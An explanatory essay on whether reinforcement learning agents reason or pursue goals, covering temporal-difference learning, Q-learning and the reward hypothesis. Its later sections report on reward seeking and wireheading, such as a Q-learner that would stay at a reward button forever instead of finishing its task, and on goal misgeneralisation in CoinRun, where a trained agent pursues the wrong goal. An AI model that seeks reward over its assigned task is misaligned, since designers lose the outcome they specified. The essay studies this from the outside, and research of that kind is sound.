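# Whether reinforcement learning agents engage in goal-directed reasoning

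## What a reinforcement learning agent is and what the question asks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Researchers have trained agents to play backgammon and Go, control robots and, more recently, work through mathematics problems in writing.

In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe a program that learns its way through a maze of 47 squares. On each square it can move up, down, left or right. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and nothing for any other move. After reaching the exit, it returns to the start for another run. The program keeps a table of 188 numbers, one for each move on each square, and each number is an estimate of the reward that will follow that move. All the numbers begin at zero, so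 on the first run the program wanders at random and takes about 1,700 steps to find the exit. When it gets there, only the number for the final move changes. Over the next runs the numbers for earlier moves rise too, from the exit back toward the start. After about 25 runs the program takes the shortest path, which is 14 steps, except when it makes an occasional random move to keep exploring.

The question is whether the trained program reasoned its way to the exit. A person with a map might reason that the left corridor is a dead end and the right one leads out, and so turn right. The program has no map. On each square, it looks up a number for each of the four moves and makes the move with the largest. Yet it takes the same route the person would, and the numbers along that route are high only because those moves led to the exit.

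Descriptions of such agents differ on whether they reason. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), a report on whether AI systems could matter morally, says the field aims to build agents that "learn, reason, and act in pursuit of specified goals". But Sutton and Barto write that systems with no model of their surroundings "cannot even think about how their environments will change" when they act. The question was still unsettled in May 2026, when philosophers and computer scientists met for UMass Amherst's *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium*. Its organisers count the relation between learning rules and human cognition among the field's underexamined commitments.

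### States, actions and rewards

Every reinforcement learning agent works in a loop. At each step it receives a state, which is the information it has about its situation, and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. In the maze, the state is the square the program is on. The usual theory assumes that the state includes everything about the past that affects what happens next.

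An agent's environment is everything outside the agent. Sutton and Barto include in it anything the agent cannot change at will, even a robot's own motors. The calculation of the reward also belongs to the environment, even when it takes place inside the robot's body, because the reward sets the task and the agent must not be able to change it.

The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. A policy may be a lookup table, or it may involve a long computation such as a search through possible futures, so we can't infer how much computation goes into a choice just from knowing that an agent has a policy. A policy may also be partly random, as the maze program's is when it explores.

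The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over time, not just at the next step. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Gₜ is the return from step t onward, Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action taken at step t, and γ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. In the maze γ is 0.95, so a run that reaches the exit in 14 steps has a return of 0.95¹³ at the start, or about 0.51, while a run of 20 steps has a return of about 0.38. Without discounting, every route that ended at the exit would have a return of 1, so the return would not favour short routes over long ones. Designers who want speed without discounting often give the agent a reward of −1 for every step instead. Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" is the claim that maximising such a sum captures everything we mean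 by a goal.

Value is the return that the agent can expect from a state, or from taking a given action in a state. It is easy to confuse with reward. Haas's *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, illustrates the difference with a cup of coffee. Drinking the coffee is rewarding. Grinding the beans is probably not, but it has a high value because it is a step toward the coffee. In the maze, only the exit gives a reward, but the squares near it come to have high values.

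Value is a prediction that depends on both the agent's surroundings and what the agent will do next. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, illustrates this with a simulated grid that has a cliff along one edge. The agent receives a reward of −100 for falling off, +50 for reaching the goal, and −1 for every other step. The squares beside the cliff have high values for an agent that follows the best policy, but low values for an agent that moves at random, even when they are close to the goal, because such an agent often falls.

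The agent does not know the true values, so it has to estimate them. The maze program uses temporal-difference learning, which shifts each estimate toward the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for what comes next.

### Agents with and without a model

Some agents also have a model, which is anything they can use to predict the next state and reward after an action. Methods that use a model to work out values or choose actions are called model-based, and those that learn values or a policy without one are called model-free.

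The maze program is model-free. Its table holds an estimate of how good it is to move right from a given square, but doesn't record which square that move leads to. A model-based program for the same maze would instead store the layout, including which square each move leads to. Before each move, it could trace several sequences of moves through the stored layout, find one that reached the exit, and take the first step of it.

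Jensen compared model-based and model-free agents on the cliff grid. The model-based agent learned the layout and rewards as it explored, then searched for the best path at each decision. It needed less experience than the model-free agent to find a good policy, but more computing time for each run. After 40 runs, Jensen moved the goal and put a small penalty at its old location. Jensen gave the model-based agent the new rewards directly, and it quickly changed its route. An agent that relied on values learned by temporal differences had no comparable way to adapt. The comparison therefore covers how an agent can use new rewards but not how it might discover them.

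This rigidity is one reason psychologists use model-free learning as a model of habit, in which a situation triggers an action regardless of the outcome's current value. Hanna and Corrado (2025) draw a similar comparison in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* Model-free learning reminds them of System 1, the fast and effortless kind of human thought in dual process theory, and planning at the moment of decision reminds them of System 2, the slow and effortful kind.

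The line between the two kinds of method is not always clear. Sutton and Barto describe a noughts-and-crosses player that stores an estimate of its chance of winning from every position. To choose a move, it considers the position each possible move would produce and usually picks the one with the highest estimate. This requires knowing the rules, so the player has a model of its own moves, but it has no model of its opponent. It can still learn to set traps that take several moves. Sutton and Barto find it striking that a program can get the effects of planning without searching through sequences of future moves. Behaviour that looks clever is therefore weak evidence about how an agent produced it.

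It also matters when an agent does its computation. The maze program learns a little after each move, but learning and acting are separate processes, and a programmer can switch off the learning and leave the acting as it was. Agents can also use a model at different times. An agent may run simulated experience through its model ahead of time to improve its table, which Sutton and Barto call background planning. When it acts, it only looks up the answer. Or it may start a fresh computation in each new state to choose a single action, which they call decision-time planning. Two agents can therefore both be model-based even though only one of them considers possible futures when it acts.

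### Where the reasoning might be

The question of whether reinforcement learning agents reason can be about different kinds of agent or different parts of one agent. Sutton and Barto define the field by the problem it tries to solve, and they count any method well suited to that problem as a reinforcement learning method. Such methods include both a lookup table and a program that searches dozens of moves ahead. Within a particular agent, reasoning might be found in the rule that updates its values, the way it chooses an action, or the computation inside the network that training produces. The last applies only to agents that use an artificial neural network, a large set of adjustable numerical connections, instead of a table. A table doesn't work when a problem has far too many states to list, such as backgammon, which has about 10²⁰. The agent then has to apply what it learned in some states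 to similar ones, often with a neural network.

Even if updating a value counts as an inference, because the program revises what it expects in light of what has just happened, that would not show that the program reasons when it acts. With updating switched off, the maze program still reaches the exit by picking the largest of four numbers, and any inferences that went into those numbers are already finished. Similarly, someone who once worked out the quickest way to the office may now walk it without thinking.

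One can just as easily build the opposite case, a program that is given a correct map of the maze and traces the possible paths before every move. It learns nothing from experience, so it has no update rule that could count as reasoning, but it is arguably working out what to do.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned by a model-free method to play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. They found representations of plans in its network, which predicted the long-term effects of its actions. When they intervened on those representations, the agent's behaviour changed. If this network plans, that is a fact about the trained network. It does not show that the training rule plans, because a model-free rule also fills in the maze program's table, which contains no plan. An update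 rule that resembled reasoning would not guarantee a network that reasons either, because the network might only have learned good responses to the situations it met.

In a trained network, the computation inside the network leads to the choice of action, but the two are worth separating because the usual description of the choice, "take the action with the highest value", can be equally true of a table and of a network. A table already contains the value. A network has to compute it from the state, and the description leaves open what that computation involves. Hanna and Corrado also distinguish between thinking as a computation that the policy carries out and thinking as an action that the policy selects. A language model does the second when it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The steps earn no reward and change nothing in the outside world, but they can lead to a better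 answer.

Keeping these places apart helps in assessing broad claims about what reinforcement learners can do. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, a talk given at the Amherst symposium, Sripada holds that a complex reinforcement learning agent can deliberate and plan, and that these capacities arise from its reinforcement learning machinery. That could be true even if no single value update is itself reasoning.

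There are four main answers to the question, and some are compatible because they concern different places where reasoning might occur. One is that value updating is a form of reasoning, since it revises expectations in light of evidence. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* (Gershman, 2015) gives this some support by tracing both reward learning and Bayesian learning, in which animals track their own uncertainty, to principles of rational design. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) uses the word "reasoning" even more broadly, allowing it to be implicit, as when people train a neural network to make good predictions.

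The opposite answer is that value updating forms habits, and that acting from habit involves no reasoning, even when the habit works well. Another answer is that only agents that search a model reason. Butlin (2023) comes close to this in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*. He attributes a minimal kind of agency to artificial reinforcement learning systems in general, and describes those that search forward through a model as capable of acting for reasons. The last answer, which the Sokoban study makes hard to dismiss, is that whether an agent reasons depends on what its trained network has learned to compute, regardless of the rule used to train it.

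## The temporal-difference update as textbooks state it

Temporal-difference (TD) learning rests on a relation between the value of a state and the value of the state that follows it. The return from any step equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the step after that, or Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁. A value is an average return, so taking the average of both sides gives:

v(s) = E[R + γv(S′)]

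Here v(s) is the true value of state s for an agent that follows a given policy. R is the reward the agent gets on leaving s, and S′ is the state it reaches. E is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. On the right-hand side, v(S′) can replace the return from S′ because the value of a state is defined as the average return from it. This is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman.

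In an example from Sutton and Barto, an agent on a grid of 25 squares moves north, south, east or west with equal probability, and γ is 0.9. The centre square has a value of 0.7, and its four neighbours have values of 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7. Moves from the centre earn no reward, so its value is 0.9 times the neighbours' average of 0.75, which is 0.675, or 0.7 when rounded.

An agent that knew every probability and reward could write down one such equation for each state and solve them all together. A model-free agent can't, because it has no probabilities with which to work out the average, and it doesn't know v(S′) either. TD learning replaces the average with the one reward and next state that the agent actually got, and it replaces v(S′) with the agent's current estimate, V(S′). The result, R + γV(S′), is the target. The agent moves its old estimate part of the way toward it:

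V(S) ← V(S) + α[R + γV(S′) − V(S)]

The arrow means "replace the number on the left with the number on the right". V(S) is the stored estimate for the state the agent has just left, and V(S′) is the one for the state it has just entered. The step size α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate moves. The quantity in square brackets is the TD error. The estimate rises if the target is larger than the old estimate and falls if the target is smaller.

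*Learning to Act*, a chapter of Poole and Mackworth's artificial intelligence textbook, explains the formula as a way of keeping a running average. Someone tracking the price of a grocery item can adjust the old average a little with each new price, without keeping a list of past prices. If prices tend to rise, recent ones should count for more, and a constant α gives them more weight. An α of 1 would discard the old estimate at every step. If a state gave a reward of 1 half the time and 0 the other half, and then the episode ended, its estimate would keep jumping between 1 and 0. With a small α, it would stay near 0.5.

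The temporal-difference update corrects one estimate with another. This works because the target includes the actual reward and discounts the estimated part. By the Bellman equation, the average target has an error of γE[V(S′) − v(S′)]. If no estimate in the table is wrong by more than 10 and γ is 0.9, the average target for any state is wrong by at most 9. A single target can still be further from the true value than the estimate it corrects.

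Sutton and Barto set out the full procedure, which they call TD(0), roughly as follows:

1. Choose a policy to evaluate and a step size. Give every state any starting estimate, except that the end state gets 0.
2. Put the agent in a starting state.
3. Take the action that the policy picks, and note the reward and the next state.
4. Update the estimate for the state the agent has just left.
5. Treat the next state as the current one and go back to step 3. At the end of the episode, go back to step 2.

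The policy is an input to this procedure, and none of the five steps changes it. An agent that ran TD(0) for a million episodes would get better at predicting its returns, but it would still follow the same policy.

### Using the estimates to choose actions

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, points out that it isn't clear how to get a policy from state values alone. To move to the neighbouring square with the highest value, an agent needs a model of which square each move leads to. The usual model-free solution is to store a value for each action in each state, as the maze program does with its 188 numbers. These action values have their own Bellman equations, and the same two substitutions turn those equations into learning rules.

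The rule called Sarsa is:

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α[R + γQ(S′, A′) − Q(S, A)]

Q(S, A) is the estimate for taking action A in state S, and A′ is the action that the agent picks in the next state. The name spells out the five things the rule uses: S, A, R, S′, A′. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, changes one term:

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α[R + γ maxₐ Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)]

The term maxₐ Q(S′, a) is the largest estimate for any action in the next state, whether or not the agent takes that action. Suppose the next state offers a left turn with an estimate of 0.2 and a right turn with an estimate of 0.8, and the agent explores by turning left. If the reward is 0 and γ is 0.9, Sarsa's target is 0.18 and Q-learning's is 0.72.

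The difference can change which route an agent learns. Sutton and Barto ran both rules on a cliff grid much like Jensen's, with both agents making a random move a tenth of the time. Q-learning learned values for the shortest path, along the edge, and its agent sometimes fell off because of the random moves. Sarsa's estimates included the penalty for those falls, so its agent learned a longer path away from the edge and collected more reward per episode during learning. Sarsa's target used the next action actually picked, and random moves near the cliff had made some of those targets very low. This explains the longer path without assuming that the agent was cautious or had taken its own clumsiness into account.

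The simplest way to choose from a table of action values is the greedy policy, which takes the action with the largest value. Designers usually add some randomness to keep the agent exploring. Under an ε-greedy policy like the maze program's, the agent takes a random action with probability ε and the greedy one otherwise. Under a Boltzmann policy, the probability of each action rises with its estimated value. Murphy compares the two policies for a choice between two actions, with ε at 0.1. The ε-greedy policy picks the action with the higher estimate 95% of the time, whether the estimates are 9 and 1 or 5.1 and 4.9. A Boltzmann policy picks it almost always in the first case but only 55% of the time in the second.

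With a finite table, both rules lead to the best possible policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. For Sarsa, the probability of random moves must also decrease to zero over time. Once the agent has learned this policy, it can act well without searching. Sutton and Barto write that the table "effectively caches the results of all one-step-ahead searches", though a model-free agent learns those results by trying actions, without carrying out the searches.

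### Three kinds of target

TD learning combines features of two older approaches. Monte Carlo methods wait until the end of an episode and use the return the agent received. Dynamic programming uses a model to average over every possible next state.

| Method | Target for V(S) | Needs a model | Uses other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | G, the actual return | No | No |
| Dynamic programming | E[R + γV(S′)], worked out from the model | Yes | Yes |
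| TD | R + γV(S′), from one actual step | No | Yes |

Suppose a state leads to X four times in five and to Y otherwise, with no reward on the step and no discounting, and the current value estimates are 10 for X and 0 for Y. Dynamic programming gives a target of 8 every time. TD gives a target of 10 after a move to X and 0 after a move to Y, and these average to about 8 over many visits. The Monte Carlo target doesn't use either estimate; it is the total reward the agent collects from that state to the end of the episode.

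Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference between Monte Carlo and TD with a drive home from work. The driver leaves the office at six and expects to take 30 minutes. Five minutes later, the driver reaches the car, sees rain, and expects to need another 35 minutes. The highway goes well, and the driver exits it 20 minutes after leaving the office, expecting to need 15 more. Then a slow truck blocks a narrow road. The driver turns into the home street after 40 minutes and arrives after 43.

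In this example the "rewards" are the minutes each leg takes, there is no discounting, and the value of a state is the expected time left. At the highway exit the estimate was 15 minutes, but the rest of the drive took 23. With α at 1/2, Monte Carlo moves the estimate halfway from 15 to 23, which gives 19. TD doesn't use the 23. The next leg took 10 minutes, and at the end of it the driver, now behind the truck, expected another 10. The target is therefore 20, and the new estimate is 17.5. The same arithmetic gives the other rows:

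| Where the driver was | Old estimate | Actual time left | New estimate, Monte Carlo | New estimate, TD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the office | 30 | 43 | 36.5 | 35 |
| Reaching the car | 35 | 38 | 36.5 | 32.5 |
| Leaving the highway | 15 | 23 | 19 | 17.5 |
| Behind the truck | 10 | 13 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Entering the home street | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Monte Carlo raises the estimate made at the car, because the drive from there took three minutes longer than expected. TD lowers it, because the highway leg took 15 minutes and the driver at the exit expected only 15 more. The estimate at the exit turned out to be far too low, but TD made its update before the driver encountered the truck.

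The TD errors over a trip add up to the Monte Carlo error for the first estimate, as long as the estimates stay fixed during the trip. The driver's predictions of the total time were 30, 40, 35, 40, 43 and 43 minutes, so the TD errors were 10, −5, 5, 3 and 0. Their sum is 13, the Monte Carlo error for leaving the office. TD can use each of these smaller errors as soon as the prediction changes. If on another day the driver is stuck in a traffic jam 25 minutes after leaving, with 25 minutes still to go, a TD learner can start raising its first estimate from 30 toward 50 while still in the jam. A Monte Carlo learner has to wait until the trip ends.

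The story includes a good deal of reasoning that is not part of the update. The driver raises the estimate at the car because rain usually slows traffic. A TD program would just store 35 as the entry for "at the car, raining", having reached it by averaging over earlier drives. Sutton and Barto also say that halving the error is probably too large a correction here, since the truck was probably bad luck. A person might well ignore the delay for that reason, but the formula moves the estimate by the same fraction of the error whatever caused the delay.

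### How credit travels back along a corridor

For example, an agent might spend several episodes in a corridor with three states, always walking from A to B to C and then out. It gets a reward of 1 for leaving C and nothing before that. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5.

In the first episode, the move from A to B produces no reward and leads to a state with an estimate of 0, so the TD error is 0 and V(A) does not change. The same happens to V(B) on the move from B to C. Leaving C gives an error of 1, and V(C) rises to 0.5. In the second episode, V(A) again stays the same. The move from B now leads to a state with an estimate of 0.5, so the target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and V(B) rises to 0.225. V(C) rises to 0.75. V(A) first changes in the third episode, when its target is 0.9 × 0.225, or about 0.20.

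| After episode | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.999 |
| True value | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Credit for the reward therefore moves back one state per episode. Someone working backward from the exit would follow the same order, reasoning that C leads out and B leads to C, so B is a good place to be. But the agent, like the maze program, never stores the fact that B leads to C. It only uses V(C) to update V(B) when it steps from B to C. If someone blocked the passage between B and C, V(B) would stay just as high until the agent next updated it.

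The pace is slow because each update looks only one step ahead. Monte Carlo learning with the same α would give A, B and C estimates of 0.405, 0.45 and 0.5 after a single episode. Other methods fall between the two, adding up several actual rewards before using an estimate. Sutton and Barto tested these on a random walk with 19 states and found that an intermediate number of steps worked best. A program can also learn faster by repeating updates on simulated steps, as the Dyna system does.

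The word "credit" is loose here because the agent in the corridor makes no choices. It would learn the same values if a conveyor belt carried it along. In a similar example from Murphy, the agent does have choices. It can move either way along a line of three states and gets a reward of 1 at one end. If γ is 0, only the last move before the reward has any value. If γ is 0.9, the move from the middle state toward the reward has a value of 0.9 and the move away has a value of about 0.73. As in the maze, discounting favours the shorter route. Murphy notes that the designer chooses γ, so the agent's apparent preference for short routes, which is the gap between 0.9 and 0.73, comes from the designer's choice.

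### The words around the formula

Early programs used temporal differences to improve their predictions of wins and rewards. The best known was Arthur Samuel's draughts player of 1959. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, studied the method separately from such systems and presented it as a way to predict "arbitrary events, not just goal-related ones". One of the paper's examples is a weather forecaster who estimates each day the chance of rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, a TD method raises its prediction for days like Monday without waiting for Saturday. With a step size α of 0.5, the new prediction would be 62.5%.

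The forecaster's version of the rule has no reward and no discount rate, and the forecaster has no influence over the rain. The rule differs from ordinary learning from examples only in that it uses the next prediction in place of the final outcome. If that rule isn't goal-directed, adding R and γ seems too small a change to make it so, because R can be any quantity that someone wants to predict, such as the minutes in the drive-home example.

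Sutton and Barto use much stronger language about agents, writing that all reinforcement learning agents "have explicit goals", meaning that an agent can judge its progress from what it senses directly. For example, a chess player knows whether they have won, and a gazelle calf knows when it has fallen over. Yet they also describe model-free methods as trial-and-error learning, "almost the opposite of planning". The two statements are compatible because the first is about the task, which the reward defines, and the second is about the method, which does not involve considering future situations before they happen. Together they imply that an agent can have a goal in Sutton and Barto's sense without working out how to reach it.

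They also compare a policy to what psychologists call stimulus–response associations, which suggests reflexes. A few paragraphs later they write that agents choose actions on the basis of "value judgments", which suggests deliberation. Both phrases can describe the same table lookup. They use "inferences" about how the environment will behave to describe what a model makes possible.

Texts from other traditions use different words for the same mathematics. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, define the field by "trial-and-error interactions with a dynamic environment" and don't mention goals in the definition. Russell and Norvig's general textbook on artificial intelligence uses "utilities", the economists' term for how much an outcome is worth. *Reinforcement Learning* (2011), a lecture for an artificial intelligence course at UMass Amherst, uses that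 book's headings and places TD under "passive learning", in which the agent follows a fixed policy and learns only how good it is. The label is fair for TD(0), but not for Sarsa or Q-learning, whose estimates help to pick the next action.

Engineers often dispense with the psychology altogether. Bertsekas, in *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, an overview of the field, describes its methods as dynamic programming for control and for sequential decisions under uncertainty. Van Roy, in a chapter also called *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, writes of stochastic control problems, while noting that models of animal behaviour inspired some of the ideas. Wu (2024), in *Value-based reinforcement learning*, a lecture at MIT that assigns Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis's book on the subject, analyses learning as the "stochastic approximation of a fixed point". Stochastic approximation is a way to find where a function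 equals zero when every measurement of it is noisy. *Stochastic approximation*, a set of course notes from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, gives the standard scheme, which Robbins and Monro proposed in 1951:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + βₙ(h(xₙ) + wₙ)

Here xₙ is the current guess, βₙ is the step size, h is the function and wₙ is the noise. TD learning fits this form. In its case, xₙ is the table of estimates, h is the average TD error in each state, and wₙ is the gap between that average and the error on a particular step. The average error is zero in every state exactly when the estimates satisfy the Bellman equation. Described this way, a TD learner solves a set of equations from noisy data. This describes the update completely without referring to a goal, a choice or an agent.

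Recent surveys still use the language of agents. Murphy writes that the agent's goal is to choose a policy that maximises its expected rewards, and treats this as a case of maximising expected utility. Murphy also distinguishes "learning" from "planning" because planning requires an explicit model of the world. More loosely, Murphy writes that an agent following an ε-greedy policy may dither because it "continually changes its mind about what to do". In the program, a random number sometimes overrides the largest estimate, and the estimates need not have changed.

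Some of the formula's labels can be read in a similar way. A "target" is the number an estimate moves toward, not something the agent is trying to achieve. An "error" is the difference between two estimates, and reducing it can make a prediction worse, as it did when the driver reached the car.

Under the TD rule for state values, large values are no better than small ones. Sutton and Barto note that the rewards would have to be negative minutes if the driver were trying to get home quickly. With positive minutes, the predictions are just as accurate, but an agent that picked the largest value would take the slowest road. The preference for large values enters when the agent's policy picks the action with the highest estimate. In Sarsa, this preference affects learning only through the actions the agent picks. It is also part of the update in Q-learning, because the max computes the target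 as if the agent will take the highest-valued action next.

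## Whether reward gives an agent a goal

Whether a Q-learner's preference for high values gives it a goal depends on what a goal is. A goal might be the reward that the designer set, something the agent acquired by learning, or just something an observer attributes to the agent because it helps predict what the agent will do. The maze program, with Q-learning as its update rule, can serve as a test case for each account.

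### The reward hypothesis

The reward hypothesis is that every goal amounts to maximising expected return. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested this with an imaginary designer, Alice, who wants a learner, Bob, to carry out a task. Alice can define the task by listing the policies she would accept, but she can convey it to Bob only by choosing rewards. She succeeds if every policy on her list has a higher value from the starting state than every policy not on it. The rewards must be Markov, meaning that they depend only on the current step, not on earlier ones.

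For some lists of acceptable policies, no rewards make every policy on the list earn more than every policy off it. In a simple version of one of the paper's examples, Bob passes through two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. Alice wants him to press one of each colour. Let r₁ and b₁ be the rewards for red and blue in the first room, and r₂ and b₂ the rewards in the second, with no discounting. The two policies Alice accepts earn r₁ + b₂ and b₁ + r₂, and the two she rejects earn r₁ + r₂ and b₁ + b₂. Both pairs add up to the same total, so the accepted policies can't both earn more than the rejected ones.

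No Markov reward can express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid either. Such rewards also can't require an agent to act randomly. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy. If that mixture is optimal, each of the three actions must be optimal too, so an agent could do just as well by always playing rock.

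Abel and colleagues drew random lists of policies for small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, they found lists that no reward could express. They also devised an efficient algorithm that finds rewards expressing a given list or shows that none exist. They tested its rewards on a Q-learner in a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent's moves often slipped sideways. Alice's list had two very cautious policies, and the Q-learner quickly learned one of them. With the usual rewards of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, its policy came close to Alice's list but did not match it.

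Some failures occur because the state leaves out necessary information. If Bob's state in the second room included the colour of the first button, Alice could reward a mismatch between the two buttons' colours.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a goal must be like for a Markov reward to express it. They treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and of gambles between histories. They proved that a matching reward exists if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms. The first four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

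- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, the ranking prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate.
- **Continuity:** if a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.
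- **Temporal γ-indifference:** adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a number γ from 0 to 1, which may depend on the step.

When all five hold, the worth u of a history that begins with step t and continues with h is:

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This has the same form as the relation between successive returns that temporal-difference learning is based on. The fifth axiom also explains the problem with the buttons. Under the axiom, giving two options the same first step can weaken or erase a preference between them, but can't reverse it. Alice's preference does reverse, since blue is better after red and red is better after blue.

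Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the field has treated the reward hypothesis as too settled. A goal expressed as a Markov reward must satisfy all five axioms, and some reasonable goals may not. Completeness rules out values that have no common measure. For example, a person might be unable to weigh happiness against justice, or a walk on the beach against breakfast. Independence rules out some attitudes to risk. Designers can avoid some of these limits by using several rewards at once. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that multidimensional rewards can pick out every set of deterministic policies except degenerate ones. Bowling and colleagues reply that this extra range requires giving up at least one axiom.

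All these results concern whether rewards can convey Alice's goals. They don't show that Bob comes to share those goals. The maze programmer wanted short routes to the exit, and the program's reward and discount rate express that goal well. But a random number generator could have put the same reward on the same square, and the program would have learned the same table. We need some fact about the program itself to say that it has a goal.

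### Whether the agent aims at reward

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a trained agent generally doesn't aim at reward, even though reward shaped it. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the robot may learn to recognise rubbish and pick it up without coming to care about the button. Turner's test is to have the agent choose between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward. A "reward optimizer" reliably chooses the reward.

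One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that seek reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for agents that seek anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if an agent gets reward only at the one red object around, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as it favours agents that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected animals for passing on their genes without producing animals that aim to do so.

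Turner later limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly based on reward. A Q-learner with a table, by contrast, learns the policy that earns the most reward, given enough exploration. Suppose one square of the maze had a button that gave a reward of 1 at every press without ending the run. Pressing it forever would give a return of 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …, which is 20, while leaving through the exit gives at most 1. A Q-learner that kept exploring and learning would eventually find the button and stay there, apart from its random moves. It would be a reward optimizer by Turner's definition, which doesn't require the agent to represent reward.

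If the programmer switched off learning before the program found the button, the program would walk past the button to the exit, and would keep doing so even if the programmer then removed the reward from the exit. So the program follows reward only while learning is switched on. After that, the trained table just repeats the moves that used to earn reward. Turner also doubts that the guarantee for tables carries over to the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

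In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes extends the argument to agents that plan. He describes a model-based agent as a planner with desires and a learning process that edits those desires whenever reward differs from what the planner expected. The planner has goals, but maximising reward is usually not one of them. For example, a child learns that eating sweets predicts reward. Once the prediction is accurate, there is no error left and the editing stops. If the child later learns that a certain brain signal also predicts the reward, the child has no reason to start desiring the signal. This argument depends on how error-driven learning works. If it is right, the same rule that makes a Q-learner follow reward can make a planner desire something other than reward, such as sweets.

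In an answer to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, Seth Herd writes that he expects highly capable reinforcement learning systems to maximise reward unless their designers take great care to prevent it.

Experiments have shown that agents can learn to pursue something other than what their designers rewarded. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills but used them to pursue the wrong goal.

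Later work showed that this depends heavily on the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces part of the problem to training for the highest average return. If the coin is somewhere unusual in only one level in a thousand, ignoring it there lowers the agent's average return by almost nothing. The alternative is to minimise the worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the agent's return and the best return possible. An agent that misses the coin in that one level then has high worst-case regret, even though the level is rare. In grid worlds, training methods based on regret were more robust, although they did not always find the policy with the smallest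 worst-case regret.

It is less clear whether the CoinRun agent had a goal at all. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done better only because it was more skilled at avoiding monsters and lava. It would behave much the same whether it wanted to reach the right-hand end or had learned to move right safely.

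The maze program can't make this kind of mistake, because its table doesn't generalise. If its state is just the square it is on, it will keep going to the exit's old position after the exit moves, until updates change the table. If the state also includes the exit's position, the entries for the new position are still zero, so the program moves at random. Neither result shows whether it was aiming at the exit or at that corner of the maze, because the table doesn't distinguish the two.

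### Goals from a history of learning

Another way to find the program's goal is to look at how its behaviour came about. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of action. A bird that enjoys eating red pellets learns to peck at them. Through this learning, an internal state comes to cause the pecking because that state occurs when red pellets are in view. For Dretske, this makes the pecking an action.

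Butlin thinks this condition is too weak, because the image classifier AlexNet also meets it. AlexNet learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of activity in its network correlates with pictures of pandas, and training made that pattern cause the answer "panda" because of that correlation. Yet AlexNet isn't pursuing a goal. Butlin contrasts it with DQN, which combines Q-learning with a neural network and learned to play Atari games.

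| | AlexNet | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A picture | The game screen |
| Feedback after each output | The correct label | The change in score and the next screen |
| Effect of an output on the next input | None | Changes what happens in the game |
| What training improves | Each answer separately | The total score over a game |

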